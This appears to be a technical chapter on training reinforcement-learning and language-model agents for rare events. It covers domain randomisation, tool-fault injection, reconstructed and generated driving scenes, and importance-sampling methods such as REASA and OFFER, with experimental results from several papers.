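Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew their training levels at random from a fixed mixture, which is a form of domain randomisation. This technique randomly sets parameters such as friction, lighting or river level for each episode, so that the agent can't rely on any one value. It is an easy way to vary a world, and many designers give each parameter a range and draw from it uniformly.

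Sampling every parameter uniformly across its range can still miss the event that matters if that event depends on several parameters at once. Suppose the river floods only when rainfall, snowmelt, soil moisture and the tide are all in the top tenth of their ranges. If each is drawn independently, this happens once in 10,000 episodes on average. Each further condition of this kind makes the flood ten times rarer.

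Independent draws also separate things that occur together in nature. Suppose that storms come on 1% of days and always bring heavy rain, high wind, a dark sky and a power cut, none of which happens otherwise. All four then occur together on 1% of days. A simulator that draws each one independently with a 1% chance produces all four together about once in 100 million episodes. In the San Francisco outage, traffic lights failed together in the same way. A simulator that switched off each light independently would almost never switch off all the lights in a district, but one with a single setting for the power supply could do so on demand.

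A designer who knows about storms can add a switch that sets the linked parameters together, and draw the other parameters at random. For combinations that nobody has thought of, an automatic search for hard environments may work better than random draws.

### False alarms

Raising a hazard's frequency changes how reliably its warning sign predicts it. Suppose the bridge ices over once in 1,000 trips, and the railings are frosty on every icy trip and on 10% of the others. The chance of ice on a frosty trip is then about 1%. Compared with a normal crossing, crossing slowly leaves the agent 1 point worse off and a skid leaves it 61 points worse off. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of ice is above one in 61, or about 1.6%, so the agent should keep its normal speed on a frosty trip.

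Suppose the designer raises the frequency of ice to one trip in five and keeps false alarms at 10%. Frost then means ice 71% of the time, and the best policy is to slow down. An agent trained in this world will also slow down on the real bridge every time it sees frost, unless the training method corrects for the altered frequencies. If the designer leaves out false alarms, frost always means ice in training, and the agent never has a reason to drive normally when it sees frost.

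Floods don't raise this difficulty. The chance of a flood, one in 1,000, is high enough to justify taking the long road even before the agent looks at the gauge, so a high reading always justifies it too. Missed warnings are the greater danger. If the simulated gauge is perfect, the agent has no reason to look at the water as well, and will have no second source of evidence when a real gauge sticks.

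### Keeping some variants back

The last step is easy to skip because training works just as well without it. But without some gauges, bridges and combinations that the agent has never seen, the designer can't tell whether it learned the rule or memorised the examples.

In the lava experiment from the first section, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds*) trained two kinds of agent to reach a goal on the far side of a lava lake. The agents got 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one point per step. They trained on a single layout, so memorising a route was enough. In the test, the safe crossing moved up or down by one cell. After a million training steps, the two kinds of agent averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the test. Some agents ran into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

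Leike and colleagues point out that agents trained on many lava layouts would not need much generalisation to pass. That is a good reason to move the lava during training, but a designer who does so needs to hold back something else for the test. An agent can pass the easiest test of this kind and still fail the hardest. For the bridge world, the easiest test is a new gauge, a harder one is a new combination such as ice during a landslide, and the hardest is an entire rule that was absent from training.

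Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models from 2025 on a text version of the lava world, without training them on the task or telling them the goal or the rewards. Average returns ranged from about −55 to −7, where about 40 was possible. At least one of the models, GPT-5-mini, had prior knowledge of lava, but in one episode it wrongly concluded that it had lined up with the gap and moved up into the lava. Language models thus start with knowledge of the hazard that the 2017 agents lacked, but this didn't guarantee that they could apply the rule. Much stronger models have appeared since. Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on this task, and both training and validation returns rose steadily.

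### Faulty tools for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts largely through tools, which are programs that look up orders, book flights or edit files. Its rare rules are about what happens when these tools fail. Designers can use fault injection to add such failures to a training environment, much as they add floods.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes six visible failures, such as timeouts and server errors, from three silent ones, in which the tool returns partial, stale or false data as if nothing were wrong. A timeout message is an obvious cue to try something else, but stale data may come with no cue, leaving the agent to choose between trusting every result and checking every result. In this environment, a repeated call can return a different value, so the agent can sometimes detect an error by repeating the call.

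A simplified rule in the same environment could teach the agent a bad habit. There, a call that times out has had no effect, so the agent can safely repeat it. Some real payment systems take the money and then time out, so an agent that learned to retry after every timeout could pay twice.

Designers also have to show the agent what a good response looks like, because an agent that never recovers on its own has no successes to learn from. *PALADIN* (2025) adds seven classes of failure to records of agents at work, cuts each record off at the failure, and has a stronger model, GPT-5, write the recovery. It also includes a dictionary of more than 55 example failures with suitable responses.

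In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of written recoveries. Their method, NoisyAgent, adds faults to simulated customer-service and booking tasks. Tool calls may fail, or their results may be cut short, contain wrong information or include irrelevant details. The simulated users may also be vague, change their minds or ramble. The underlying task stays the same, so that the faults make it harder but not impossible.

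For each task, the agent makes 64 attempts. At first, none contain faults. The program then adds faults to some attempts and compares the success rates with and without them. When the gap for one type of fault falls below 5 percentage points, the program makes that type more frequent and more severe. At most half of the attempts contain faults.

The program scores each attempt relative to others under the same conditions, using the formula (r − μ)/σ, where r is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for its group. Suppose the agent makes equal numbers of clean and faulty attempts and succeeds on 80% of the clean ones and 20% of the faulty ones. If all the attempts were scored as one group, every success would get +1 and every failure −1. When the two kinds are scored separately, a success despite faults gets +2 and a clean success gets +0.5, so the rarer successes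 have more weight.

Chen and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model and tested them on AgentNoiseBench, a benchmark with faulty tools and difficult users. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed. "Ordinary" is the reinforcement-learning method that NoisyAgent builds on.

| Task area | 8B, ordinary | 8B, NoisyAgent | 32B, ordinary | 32B, NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
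| Retail | 31.8 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 43.2 |
| Airline | 32.5 | 38.0 | 39.0 | 46.0 |
| Telecom | 34.4 | 38.4 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| Delivery | 16.0 | 21.5 | 23.8 | 28.8 |
| In-store services | 15.0 | 16.3 | 17.5 | 22.0 |
| Travel | 2.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

NoisyAgent did better in all 12 comparisons, but only by about 1 to 7 percentage points. Even the larger model failed more than half of the tasks in every area.

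Too many faults can also disrupt training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested this by randomly returning a simple error message when a 3-billion-parameter agent called a tool.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, test performance stayed fairly stable at error rates of up to 5% per call, but learning became slower and less stable at 10%. Even at 5%, an agent that makes 20 calls has a 64% chance of meeting at least one error. The results suggest a limit on exposure for small models, at least when the errors start at full strength. NoisyAgent may have been able to exceed that limit because of its gradual schedule.

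Designers can also base the faults on recorded errors. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 177,700 tool results from existing benchmarks, of which 24,510 were errors, and sorted the errors into eight families. They then injected all eight in equal proportion, so that the agent would meet the rarest ones often enough to learn how to recover. When an attempt goes wrong, their program returns to the state just before the first mistake, gives the agent a hint and lets it try again. It keeps only the successful retries and deletes the hint from them, so that the agent learns to recover without one.

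For testing, a designer may prefer to choose when a rare event occurs rather than leave it to chance. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes an evaluation on 24 tasks in which the experimenters control the tools and can insert a fault only at a chosen step. In the simulated river, the designer can likewise set a flood for the trip when the agent has most reason to hurry.

### Hazards that nobody listed

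The main objection to this approach is that designers include only the hazards they have thought of. Even error logs record only what has already gone wrong. The mouse experiments support this objection. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues left out every level that distinguished the shortcut from the real goal, training on randomly drawn levels could not teach the agent the difference. An automatic search for levels could do so only if it could edit ordinary levels into the missing kind.

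One reply is that an agent that meets many different faults may learn a general habit of noticing when something is wrong. It might then stop at a bridge with a new problem because the bridge looks odd, even though no rule in training covered that problem. The CoinRun agent did learn something broader than its examples, since it trained with coins in one-fifth of the level and then found them everywhere. Chen and colleagues also report that training with faults improved results on fault-free benchmarks, and suggest that such training teaches agents more generally to recover from errors and adapt to surprises.

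Dong and colleagues come closest to testing the reply. Their agent scored 29.1 overall on AgentNoiseBench, compared with 12.3 for the model they started from. They describe the benchmark's noise as unseen, but it consists of tool and user noise, and their training included faulty tools and corrections from users, so this is not clearly a test of unforeseen hazards. Much of the gain also reflects a better agent overall. On the customer-service half of the benchmark, noise reduced the original model's clean score by 23% and the trained model's by 26%. On the other half, it reduced them by 61% and 30%, which looks more like a gain in robustness, though the original model's scores there were very low to begin with.

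A more direct test would train an agent on seven of the eight families of tool error and test it on the eighth, alongside an agent trained on the same tasks without faults. Dong and colleagues trained on all eight, so their results can't establish whether the training carries over to an unseen family. That may depend on which family the designer leaves out, since experience of strong storms helped the cyclone forecasters only where the physics was similar. An agent that has learned to handle timeouts may well cope with a server error but still accept a stale price without checking it.

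## Generating rare situations from recorded data and learned simulators

Driving logs contain hazards that no designer thought to list. Fleets of cars record drivers cutting in, pedestrians stepping into the road and lorries blocking a lane. Engineers can find moments in these recordings that the agent would handle badly, rebuild each scene as a simulation, change what the other road users do, and train the agent in the simulation by reinforcement learning. Li, Chen and colleagues describe a pipeline of this kind in *World Engine* (2026). They tested it first on a public dataset and then on a commercial driving system from Huawei.

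### Finding the scenes

Li and colleagues pre-trained a policy to imitate the human drivers in nuPlan, a public collection of driving logs, before a later stage of reinforcement learning. To find where the policy failed, they ran its planned path for each of about 50,000 recorded scenes through a simple simulator that represents road users as boxes on a map. All other road users moved exactly as in the recording. They kept the 5,340 scenes in which the car hit something or left the road.

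That is about one scene in ten, so these scenes are much more common than the flood. The list contains the scenes where this particular policy fails, so a better policy would produce a shorter one. At Huawei, where the policy had far more training data, a much smaller share of scenes made the list. The filter is also crude because recorded traffic can't react. A car that brakes earlier than the human did may be hit from behind by a driver who would have slowed down in reality.

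A more serious limitation, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the search can find only the kinds of event that somebody recorded. If no car in the fleet ever came to a flooded bridge, the logs won't contain one.

### Rebuilding them in three dimensions

A recording contains only the camera views along the path the human took. To practise, the agent must be able to take a different path and receive the views from there. Li and colleagues generate these views with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of soft-edged coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, an orientation, a size, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing angle. A program projects the blobs onto an image, compares the result with the real camera frame and adjusts the blobs until the two match closely. Distances from lidar, a laser sensor, help keep the blobs at the right depth.

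A typical reconstruction covers 11 seconds of driving, three before the key moment and eight after it. One set of blobs represents the street and buildings, and each moving object has its own set, so a program can move or delete a car without changing the street. Rendering is fast enough for thousands of runs per scene. But the images get worse as the policy's car moves away from the recorded route, and these errors may affect what the policy learns.

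### Changing what the other drivers do

A reconstruction by itself replays only one encounter. To get variations, Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model on recorded traffic. The model learns to remove random noise from examples. It can then start from pure noise and generate plausible new paths for all the road users in a scene at once, with different noise producing different paths. An engineer can also fix where a road user must end up and have the model fill in the path.

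Li and colleagues use this control in two ways. "Scenario copy" moves the endpoints of nearby road users by less than a metre to create a slightly different version of the same encounter. "Intent attack" picks one of the vehicles nearest to the agent's car and gives it a destination within a metre or two of the agent's own, which often leads to a conflict such as an aggressive cut-in.

The program discards any version in which a vehicle leaves the road or the starting positions make a collision unavoidable. As in the bridge world, the agent must have some available action that helps.

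### Practising without forgetting

The policy then drives in these scenes and receives a reward at each step. With shortened symbols, the formula is

r = c × d × (5p + 5t + 2m) / 12.

Here c is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one stationary object and 0 if it hits a moving road user. The term d is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 otherwise. Progress along the route, p, runs from 0 to 1. The term t is 1 if the car is more than a second away from any collision at current speeds, and m is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

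Because c and d multiply everything else, a car that hits a cyclist gets no reward for a smooth ride. A car that stands still in a safe place gets 7/12, or about 0.58, as does a car that makes full progress in comfort but comes within a second of a collision. Li and colleagues found that weighting progress and time to collision equally helped to prevent the car from stopping for good or rushing through near misses. Standing still, the driving equivalent of never crossing the bridge, earns 0.42 less per step than driving well.

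Practising only emergencies could make the policy worse at everyday driving. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for departing from the pre-trained policy:

maximise E[R − λ Σ KL(π(·|oₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|oₜ))].

R is the return, oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, π is the policy in training and π_ref is the pre-trained policy. The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' choices differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues also mix recorded driving into the training. At Huawei, they used five million ordinary clips alongside one million generated ones.

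On nuPlan, practice took 11 hours, compared with 179 hours for pre-training. The process could be repeated on the improved policy's new failures, but several rounds tended to make this fairly small policy unstable.

### Results on nuPlan

Li and colleagues tested the policies on 288 difficult scenes from separate logs. Each run lasted four seconds, and the car succeeded if it neither caused a collision nor left the road. The overall score, out of 100, combined safety, progress and comfort.

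| Training after imitation | Success rate (%) | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.66 | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| Ordinary logs | 69.63 | 51.02 | 60.21 |
| Rare logs | 73.35 | 51.86 | 62.78 |
| Fixed replays of generated rare scenes | 87.20 | 32.49 | 63.22 |
| Interactive practice, no behaviour model | 77.96 | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| Full World Engine | 88.89 | 47.66 | 70.12 |

The full system raised the success rate from about 74% of scenes to 89%. Further reinforcement learning on recorded scenes, ordinary or rare, didn't raise it, and further imitation of the human drivers in rare scenes raised it only to 74.51%.

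Training on fixed replays brought the policy's success rate within 1.7 percentage points of the full system's, a difference of about five scenes out of 288. But the policy made much less progress than it had before this training, which suggests that it avoided collisions partly by hanging back. The full system raised the success rate and kept progress about the same. A test that counted only failures would have rated the two almost equally.

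Li and colleagues chose test scenes in which baseline policies tend to fail, so a changed policy might do better there partly by luck. The drop after training on ordinary logs suggests that this effect was small. The test also used the same kind of reconstruction that the policy had practised in, so it can't show how much of the gain would carry over to a real street.

### Practice compared with more data

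Li and colleagues pre-trained driving policies on between 12,000 and 103,000 scenes. With more data, performance kept improving in common scenes but levelled off in rare ones. A policy pre-trained on 50,000 scenes and then trained further in World Engine outperformed one pre-trained on all 103,000.

It is less clear how much ordinary data would be needed to match the practice. *World Engine* gives a factor of about 10 in its main text and about 14 in a figure caption. Both are extrapolations, since even a factor of 10 means going from 50,000 scenes to 500,000, and the largest experiment used about a fifth of that. The curve has nearly flattened, so a small change in the fit can change the estimate a lot. The safest conclusion is that practice was more useful than doubling the data.

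### Results on Huawei's system

Li and colleagues applied the same pipeline to Huawei's base policy, which had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving in over 100 cities. They compared the policies before and after practice in Huawei's simulator, running on the computers that go into its cars.

| Simulated scenarios | Number | Event | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Collision | 45.5% |
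| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Dangerously short time to collision | 13.4% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collision with pedestrian or cyclist | 15.8% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collision at an intersection | 24.1% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collision with a moving object | 13.2% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collision with a stationary object | 20.0% |

Li and colleagues' project page presents the 45.5% as a general fall in the collision rate, but in the paper it applies only to cut-ins. The other collision figures are between 13% and 24%. The larger figure for cut-ins is plausible, because intent attack creates this kind of conflict, whereas the behaviour model is weaker at imitating pedestrians and cyclists. Common driving also improved, which is encouraging.

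Li and colleagues then drove a car about 200 km around Shanghai, in two daytime runs and one at night. The policy that had practised needed no intervention, while the base policy needed one, when it tried to accelerate as another car began to merge into its lane. This is too little data to establish a difference in failure rates, but the incident shows that the base policy's weakness with cut-ins was not just a product of the simulator.

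### Waymo's generated worlds

A reconstruction is limited to places that a car has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo announced a different approach, the Waymo World Model. A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to the agent's actions. Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar readings.

Waymo built its simulation model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry learn only from the driving data that their companies collect. Waymo's cars may never have encountered a tornado, but videos from elsewhere can show what one looks like. Ordinary videos don't contain lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar data that matches its video. Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a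 tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture.

Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. Driving action control sets what the car does, so engineers can check, for example, whether it could have safely gone ahead when it actually yielded. Scene layout control sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Language control lets engineers type a request for a different time of day, different weather or an entirely new scene.

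These controls could presumably have helped Waymo rehearse for the dark traffic lights of the San Francisco power cut, but not for the backlog of requests for remote help, because a simulation of one car's sensors would not include it.

Waymo's announcement shows generated scenes but reports no measured safety gain. It doesn't compare a policy trained with the World Model to one trained without it, or say how often generated events unfold as they would in reality.

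Training in a learned simulator can work for ordinary driving. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way and ran it in a real driver-assistance system. Rare events are harder because the simulator's own training data also contains few of them.

### When the simulator leaves out the crash

A learned simulator might generate a flood that looks realistic but lets a car drive through it as if the road were dry. An agent that practised in this simulator would learn that flooded bridges are safe to cross.

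*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a test for this kind of error. The researchers took 100 dashcam videos that end in a crash involving the car with the camera. They gave each world model one frame and the path the car really took, asked it to generate what came next, and watched the results to count the collisions. When the frame came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of the scenes.

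Most often, these models avoided the crash by making the camera car slow down, stop or otherwise depart from its specified path. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at the same speed so the gap never closed, or the scene froze. Sometimes the other vehicle swerved or disappeared. In one example, Vista removes a van that crosses in front of the car.

This probably happens because drivers who record data for research avoid most crashes, so even the dangerous situations in the training data nearly always end well. Standard measures of video quality don't reveal the problem, because a video of a van fading away can still look realistic from frame to frame.

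The researchers trained a new model on roughly equal amounts of ordinary driving and footage from an accident dataset, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. The model generated the collision in 86% of the scenes.

They also tested whether this affects decisions. In six trials, a van approached a dummy pedestrian on a cart, and each model's predictions helped determine whether to brake or drive on. Vista's predictions led to the right choice every time before the dummy moved, but only 30% of the time once it was crossing. The new model's predictions did so 90% of the time before the crossing and every time during it.

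The effect on a policy in training would depend on the stakes. Suppose a learned simulator showed a flood on only 9% of the crossings with a high gauge reading. Crossing would still return about −440 on average, so the agent would learn to take the long road. But this assumes that the simulator samples each run independently. If it always left that bridge dry, the agent would earn 11 every time and learn to ignore the gauge. The 9% for Vista is a share of scenes, so it doesn't measure how often repeated runs of one scene would include the crash.

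Correcting the optimism can create false alarms. On 50 safe clips from the accident dataset, the new model generated a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for each of the older models. On 100 clips of ordinary driving from another dataset, no model exceeded 1%. If one moment in 1,000 led to a crash, a model with 86% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate would still be wrong about more than nine in ten of the crashes it predicted. An agent trained in such a simulator could become too cautious, like the one that slowed down whenever it saw frost.

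### Borrowing mistakes from another simulator

Videos of other drivers' accidents don't cover every mistake an agent might make. For *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) generated such mistakes in CARLA, a conventional driving simulator with hand-built streets and physics. An expert program drove for one second, then another program took over for four seconds. It might swerve, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and accelerate into the car ahead.

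Yang and colleagues trained a model on 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator, about half of them hazardous, along with four million clips from online driving videos and 85,000 clips from a dataset with precise records of the car's path. The real footage shows the model what streets look like, and the CARLA clips show it what happens when somebody drives badly.

To check whether ReSim follows instructions, Yang and colleagues gave it a path, generated a video and used another network to estimate the path the car took in the video. On unfamiliar real scenes with expert driving, the average error was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without the CARLA data and 0.86 with it. Real videos had an error of 0.58, so some of the remaining error comes from the measurement. For bad driving there was no recording to compare with, so they asked 15 people to choose between the models' videos. ReSim won the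 most votes for both realism and following the path.

Another experiment used 300 scenes in which one of two driving policies failed and the other succeeded. Each policy proposed a path, the world model ReSim generated a video of the outcome, and a reward model trained in CARLA scored the video. The table gives the driving scores, out of 100.

| How the path was chosen | Driving score |
|---|---|
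| Always the first policy | 47.7 |
| Always the second policy | 47.2 |
| Average of the two paths | 66.8 |
| Vista | 59.2 |
| ReSim without CARLA data | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

Using Vista gave worse results than averaging the two paths, so using a poor world model can be worse than using none. The CARLA data added 4.4 points to ReSim's score, but always choosing the better path would have added another 20.

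ReSim learned about crashes partly from CARLA, so it may also have learned CARLA's errors. Yang and colleagues had not yet trained an agent inside ReSim. Generating four seconds of video took two minutes on one graphics processor, so generating 100,000 such episodes would take about 139 days.

Training an agent inside a learned world could also expose errors that a fixed set of test scenes misses, because an agent that searches for high returns will tend to find places where the simulator gives higher returns than the real environment would. *SAFER* (2026) describes a related difficulty for programs that plan with a world model. In situations the model has not covered, its errors can lead the program to pick bad actions, and the program would have to fail in order to gather the data that could correct those errors. SAFER's remedy resembles ReSim's in that partly trained agents drive in simulation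 until the consequences of their mistakes play out. An expert program then labels each situation with the right action and its value.

### Mixing simulated and real driving

Even with a faithful simulator, researchers must decide how much simulated data to use. In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the real data fixed at about 100,000 scenes and added increasing numbers of simulated ones. They used Gaussian splatting, as World Engine does, but mainly changed the position of the agent's own car, moving it up to 20 metres along the road or two metres sideways. They then let the other traffic react and had a program demonstrate a good way to continue.

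They trained three types of driving policy, one in two sizes, and tested each on a set of hard scenes and a broad set of over 12,000 real scenes. Scores are out of 100.

| Policy | Hard scenes, real data | Hard scenes, mixed data | Broad set, real data | Broad set, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 30.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 32.6 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 38.3 | 46.9 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
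| GTRS-Dense, larger | 41.9 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

All four policies improved on both tests. The hard test has one stage with real images and one with images generated by Gaussian splatting, and every policy gained more in the second stage. DiffusionDrive gained 0.8 points on the real images and 6.3 on the generated ones. This may be because the generated stage puts the car in unusual positions, which the extra training was meant to prepare the policies for. The policies may also have become used to the look of generated images.

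Simulated scenes were more useful when the other cars behaved realistically, and 120,000 scenes in which they reacted to the agent helped more than 141,000 in which they didn't. Better image quality also helped, but even flawed images were better than no simulated data. On the hard test, Tian and colleagues' larger GTRS-Dense policy scored 41.9 without simulated data, 44.5 with about 20,000 scenes from poor reconstructions, and 46.1 with the same number from good ones.

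The best demonstrations came from a planning program that searched for any good path out of the situation. A more conservative method, which steered the car back toward the human driver's path, stopped helping sooner because its examples were less varied.

The right amount of simulated data depended on the policy. DiffusionDrive kept improving as Tian and colleagues added more, while LTF began to get worse once there was as much simulated data as real data. Tian and colleagues attribute this difference to LTF's design, which produces a single path. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that averages them may drive straight into the obstacle. DiffusionDrive can represent both options and choose one.

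## Sampling rare events more often and correcting the estimate

A simulator can flood the bridge on every second crossing, but the agent then trains on a bridge far more dangerous than the real one. Importance sampling adds the extra floods and then corrects for them. The program draws situations from a proposal distribution, which changes how often each situation occurs, and multiplies each result by a weight that undoes the change.

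### Where the weights come from

Let x be a situation, such as a crossing with or without a flood, and let L(x) be the loss it brings. The natural distribution gives x the probability p(x), and the proposal distribution gives it q(x). The average loss in the real environment is

E_p[L] = Σ p(x) L(x) = Σ q(x) [p(x) / q(x)] L(x) = E_q[wL], with w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

The middle step multiplies and divides by q(x), and the ratio w(x) is the importance weight. A program can sample from q, multiply each loss by its weight and take an ordinary average. The result is correct on average for any proposal q that gives some probability to every situation with a loss. If the simulator never produced floods at night, the estimate would omit their losses, whatever the weights.

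Each bridge crossing has a 0.001 probability of a flood that causes a loss of 5,000, so the expected flood loss is 5 per crossing. At the natural frequency, estimating the expected loss to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 100,000 crossings, because that precision requires about 100 floods.

If the simulator instead floods the bridge on half of the crossings, each flood has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. It therefore counts as 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 in the average, and each dry crossing counts as 0. The average is still 5, but the standard deviation of a single sample falls from 158 to 5, so about 100 crossings now give the same 10% error.

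### The ideal proposal

Half isn't even the best rate for this estimate. If every simulated crossing floods, each has a weight of 0.001 and contributes exactly 5, so a single crossing gives the right answer. This is a zero-variance proposal. For any loss that is never negative, its formula is

q*(x) = p(x) L(x) / E_p[L].

Under this proposal, w(x)L(x) equals E_p[L] for every sample. The formula contains the average that the program is trying to estimate, but it is still a useful guide because it implies that a program should sample each situation in proportion to its probability times the size of its consequences.

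The best flood rate changes if the goal is to estimate the whole return from blind crossing, because dry crossings then count too. They contribute 10.989 to the average, and floods contribute −5. Because these contributions have opposite signs, no proposal removes all the variance, but sampling each outcome in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution minimizes it. The best flood rate is then 5/(5 + 10.989), or about 0.31. At that rate, every dry crossing has a weighted return of about +16 and every flood about −16, and the average is still 5.989. Reaching a 10% error takes about 610 crossings, compared with 70,000 at the natural rate.

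### REASA: learning how often to trigger the event

In practice nobody knows these contributions in advance, so Frank and colleagues designed an algorithm called REASA (rare events adaptive stochastic approximation) that estimates them while it estimates the value of a fixed policy. The designer supplies the rare states and the true probability ε(s) of entering them, and the simulator must let the program change that probability. The program doesn't need to know anything else about the dynamics.

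REASA builds on temporal-difference (TD) learning, which keeps an estimated value V(s) for each state. After every step, it moves V(s) toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. REASA adds a weight and an adjustable event rate ε̂(s), which starts at one half. The description of one step below omits a mechanism that spreads each correction over earlier states.

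1. The agent acts in state s, and the simulator triggers the rare event with probability ε̂(s).
2. The program computes the weight w, which is ε(s)/ε̂(s) if the event happened and (1 − ε(s))/(1 − ε̂(s)) if it didn't.
3. It updates the value estimate: V(s) ← V(s) + α[w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)]. Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate.
4. If the event happened, the program updates T(s), a running average of ε(s)(r + γV(s′)). Otherwise it updates U(s), a running average of (1 − ε(s))(r + γV(s′)). These are the contributions of rare and ordinary steps to the value of s.
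5. It sets the new event rate to |T(s)| / (|T(s)| + |U(s)|), with a floor and a ceiling so that neither kind of step disappears from the sample.

For a single bridge crossing, the first flood gives T = −5 and the first dry crossing gives U = 10.989, so the rate settles at 0.31 as soon as both have occurred. In most problems the rate takes longer to settle, because rewards vary and the value estimates in step 4 are still changing.

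Frank and colleagues first tested REASA on small random processes with ten ordinary states and one rare one. The chance of entering the rare state was 0.001 per step, and the average reward for doing so was 10,000, compared with about 1 for an ordinary step. They gave ordinary TD learning a big advantage by counting every 2,300 of its transitions as one step, so that each counted step had a 90% chance of including at least one rare event. Over 5,000 counted steps, TD learning used 11.5 million transitions and REASA used 5,000, but REASA was still more accurate. It also did almost as well as an older method that needs to know and control every transition probability in the simulator.

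The second test used the telecommunication network from the first section, with ten cities and a simple policy that joins them in a tree of nine links. Each link fails with probability 1/1,460 per day, or about once every four years. The chance that at least one of the nine fails on a given day is about 0.0062, although the paper gives 0.00896. Under REASA, the simulated chance settled at 0.155, as if each link failed every 54 days. REASA's value estimate converged quickly, while TD learning's estimates swung widely and reached the same value only in much longer runs. Speed matters here because each episode simulates ten years of traffic, with a new routing calculation every day.

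### Learning the policy as well

REASA can show that a tree-shaped network is a bad design, but it doesn't find a better one. In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) use REASA's weights in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and so can improve the policy. They prove that the basic version converges to the best policy. Their agent manages programs on servers near mobile users, deciding when to move a program as its user travels and whether to pay for a backup in case a server fails.

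In a simulation with 13 users, nine access points and a 1% failure rate, a neural-network version of their method had higher costs in normal periods than an agent trained at the natural failure rate, but lower costs during failures and overall. The extra cost in normal periods was mostly for backups, and works like an insurance premium.

FIRE still requires the designer to specify the rare event. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) removes that requirement by learning the proposal distribution together with the policy, alternating between updates to each.

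The primary update improves the policy. The program samples an episode from the current proposal and computes the usual policy gradient g . It then multiplies g by the weight of the whole episode,

W = [p(s₁) / q(s₁)] × Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The probabilities of the agent's own actions cancel because the same policy acts under both distributions. The program also sets a separate step size for each policy parameter, because some parameters may matter only in rare episodes, where rewards can be a thousand times larger. A single step size would be far too big for those parameters or far too small for the rest.

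The secondary update changes the proposal's parameters in the direction that reduces the variance of the weighted gradient, summed over its components. Because the weights keep the average gradient the same under every proposal, reducing E_q[W²‖g‖²] is enough. OFFER therefore favours episodes that have a large effect on how the policy should change, which are not always the episodes with the largest losses. Ciosek and Whiteson prove that the policy converges to a local optimum under several conditions, including that the proposal never rules anything out. With a poor proposal that meets these conditions, the policy still converges, but more slowly.

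They tested OFFER on mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, they shifted the landscape, which changed when the car should go forwards or backwards, and multiplied the penalties by 1,000. An ordinary policy-gradient method got better at normal episodes, but its average penalty hardly changed because the rare episodes dominated it. OFFER did much better on average. It learned to sample rare episodes about 80% of the time when the agent could tell which kind of episode it was in, and about 90% when it couldn't.

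Those rates roughly match the formula for the ideal proposal. If both kinds of episode took equally long, rare ones would contribute 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the average penalty and normal ones 0.99, so rare episodes would account for 91% of it. The match needn't be exact, because OFFER minimises the variance of the gradient, not of the penalty.

The drawback was slower learning in normal episodes, at least when the agent had separate features for normal and rare episodes. When it used the same features for both, it started slowly but soon caught up, because what it learned in the rare episodes carried over. In a harder version, the rare event happened only if two triggers were both on, and two other settings made the road slippery or the car jittery. OFFER learned to turn up both triggers, while the other two settings varied from run to run.

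OFFER must still encounter an event before it can learn to sample it more often. If the first proposal floods the bridge once in a million crossings, the secondary update may go a long time without a flood to learn from. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, call this the cold-start barrier. To estimate the probability of a rare event, they first search for regions where it occurs, then refine the proposal.

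### ALOQ: a model in place of weights

Paul and colleagues' method, ALOQ, fits a statistical model that predicts the return for any combination of a policy and a setting of the environment variable. It picks a promising policy, then simulates the setting that would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average return. Since the model makes a prediction for every setting, ALOQ can average those predictions over the natural distribution of settings without using weights.

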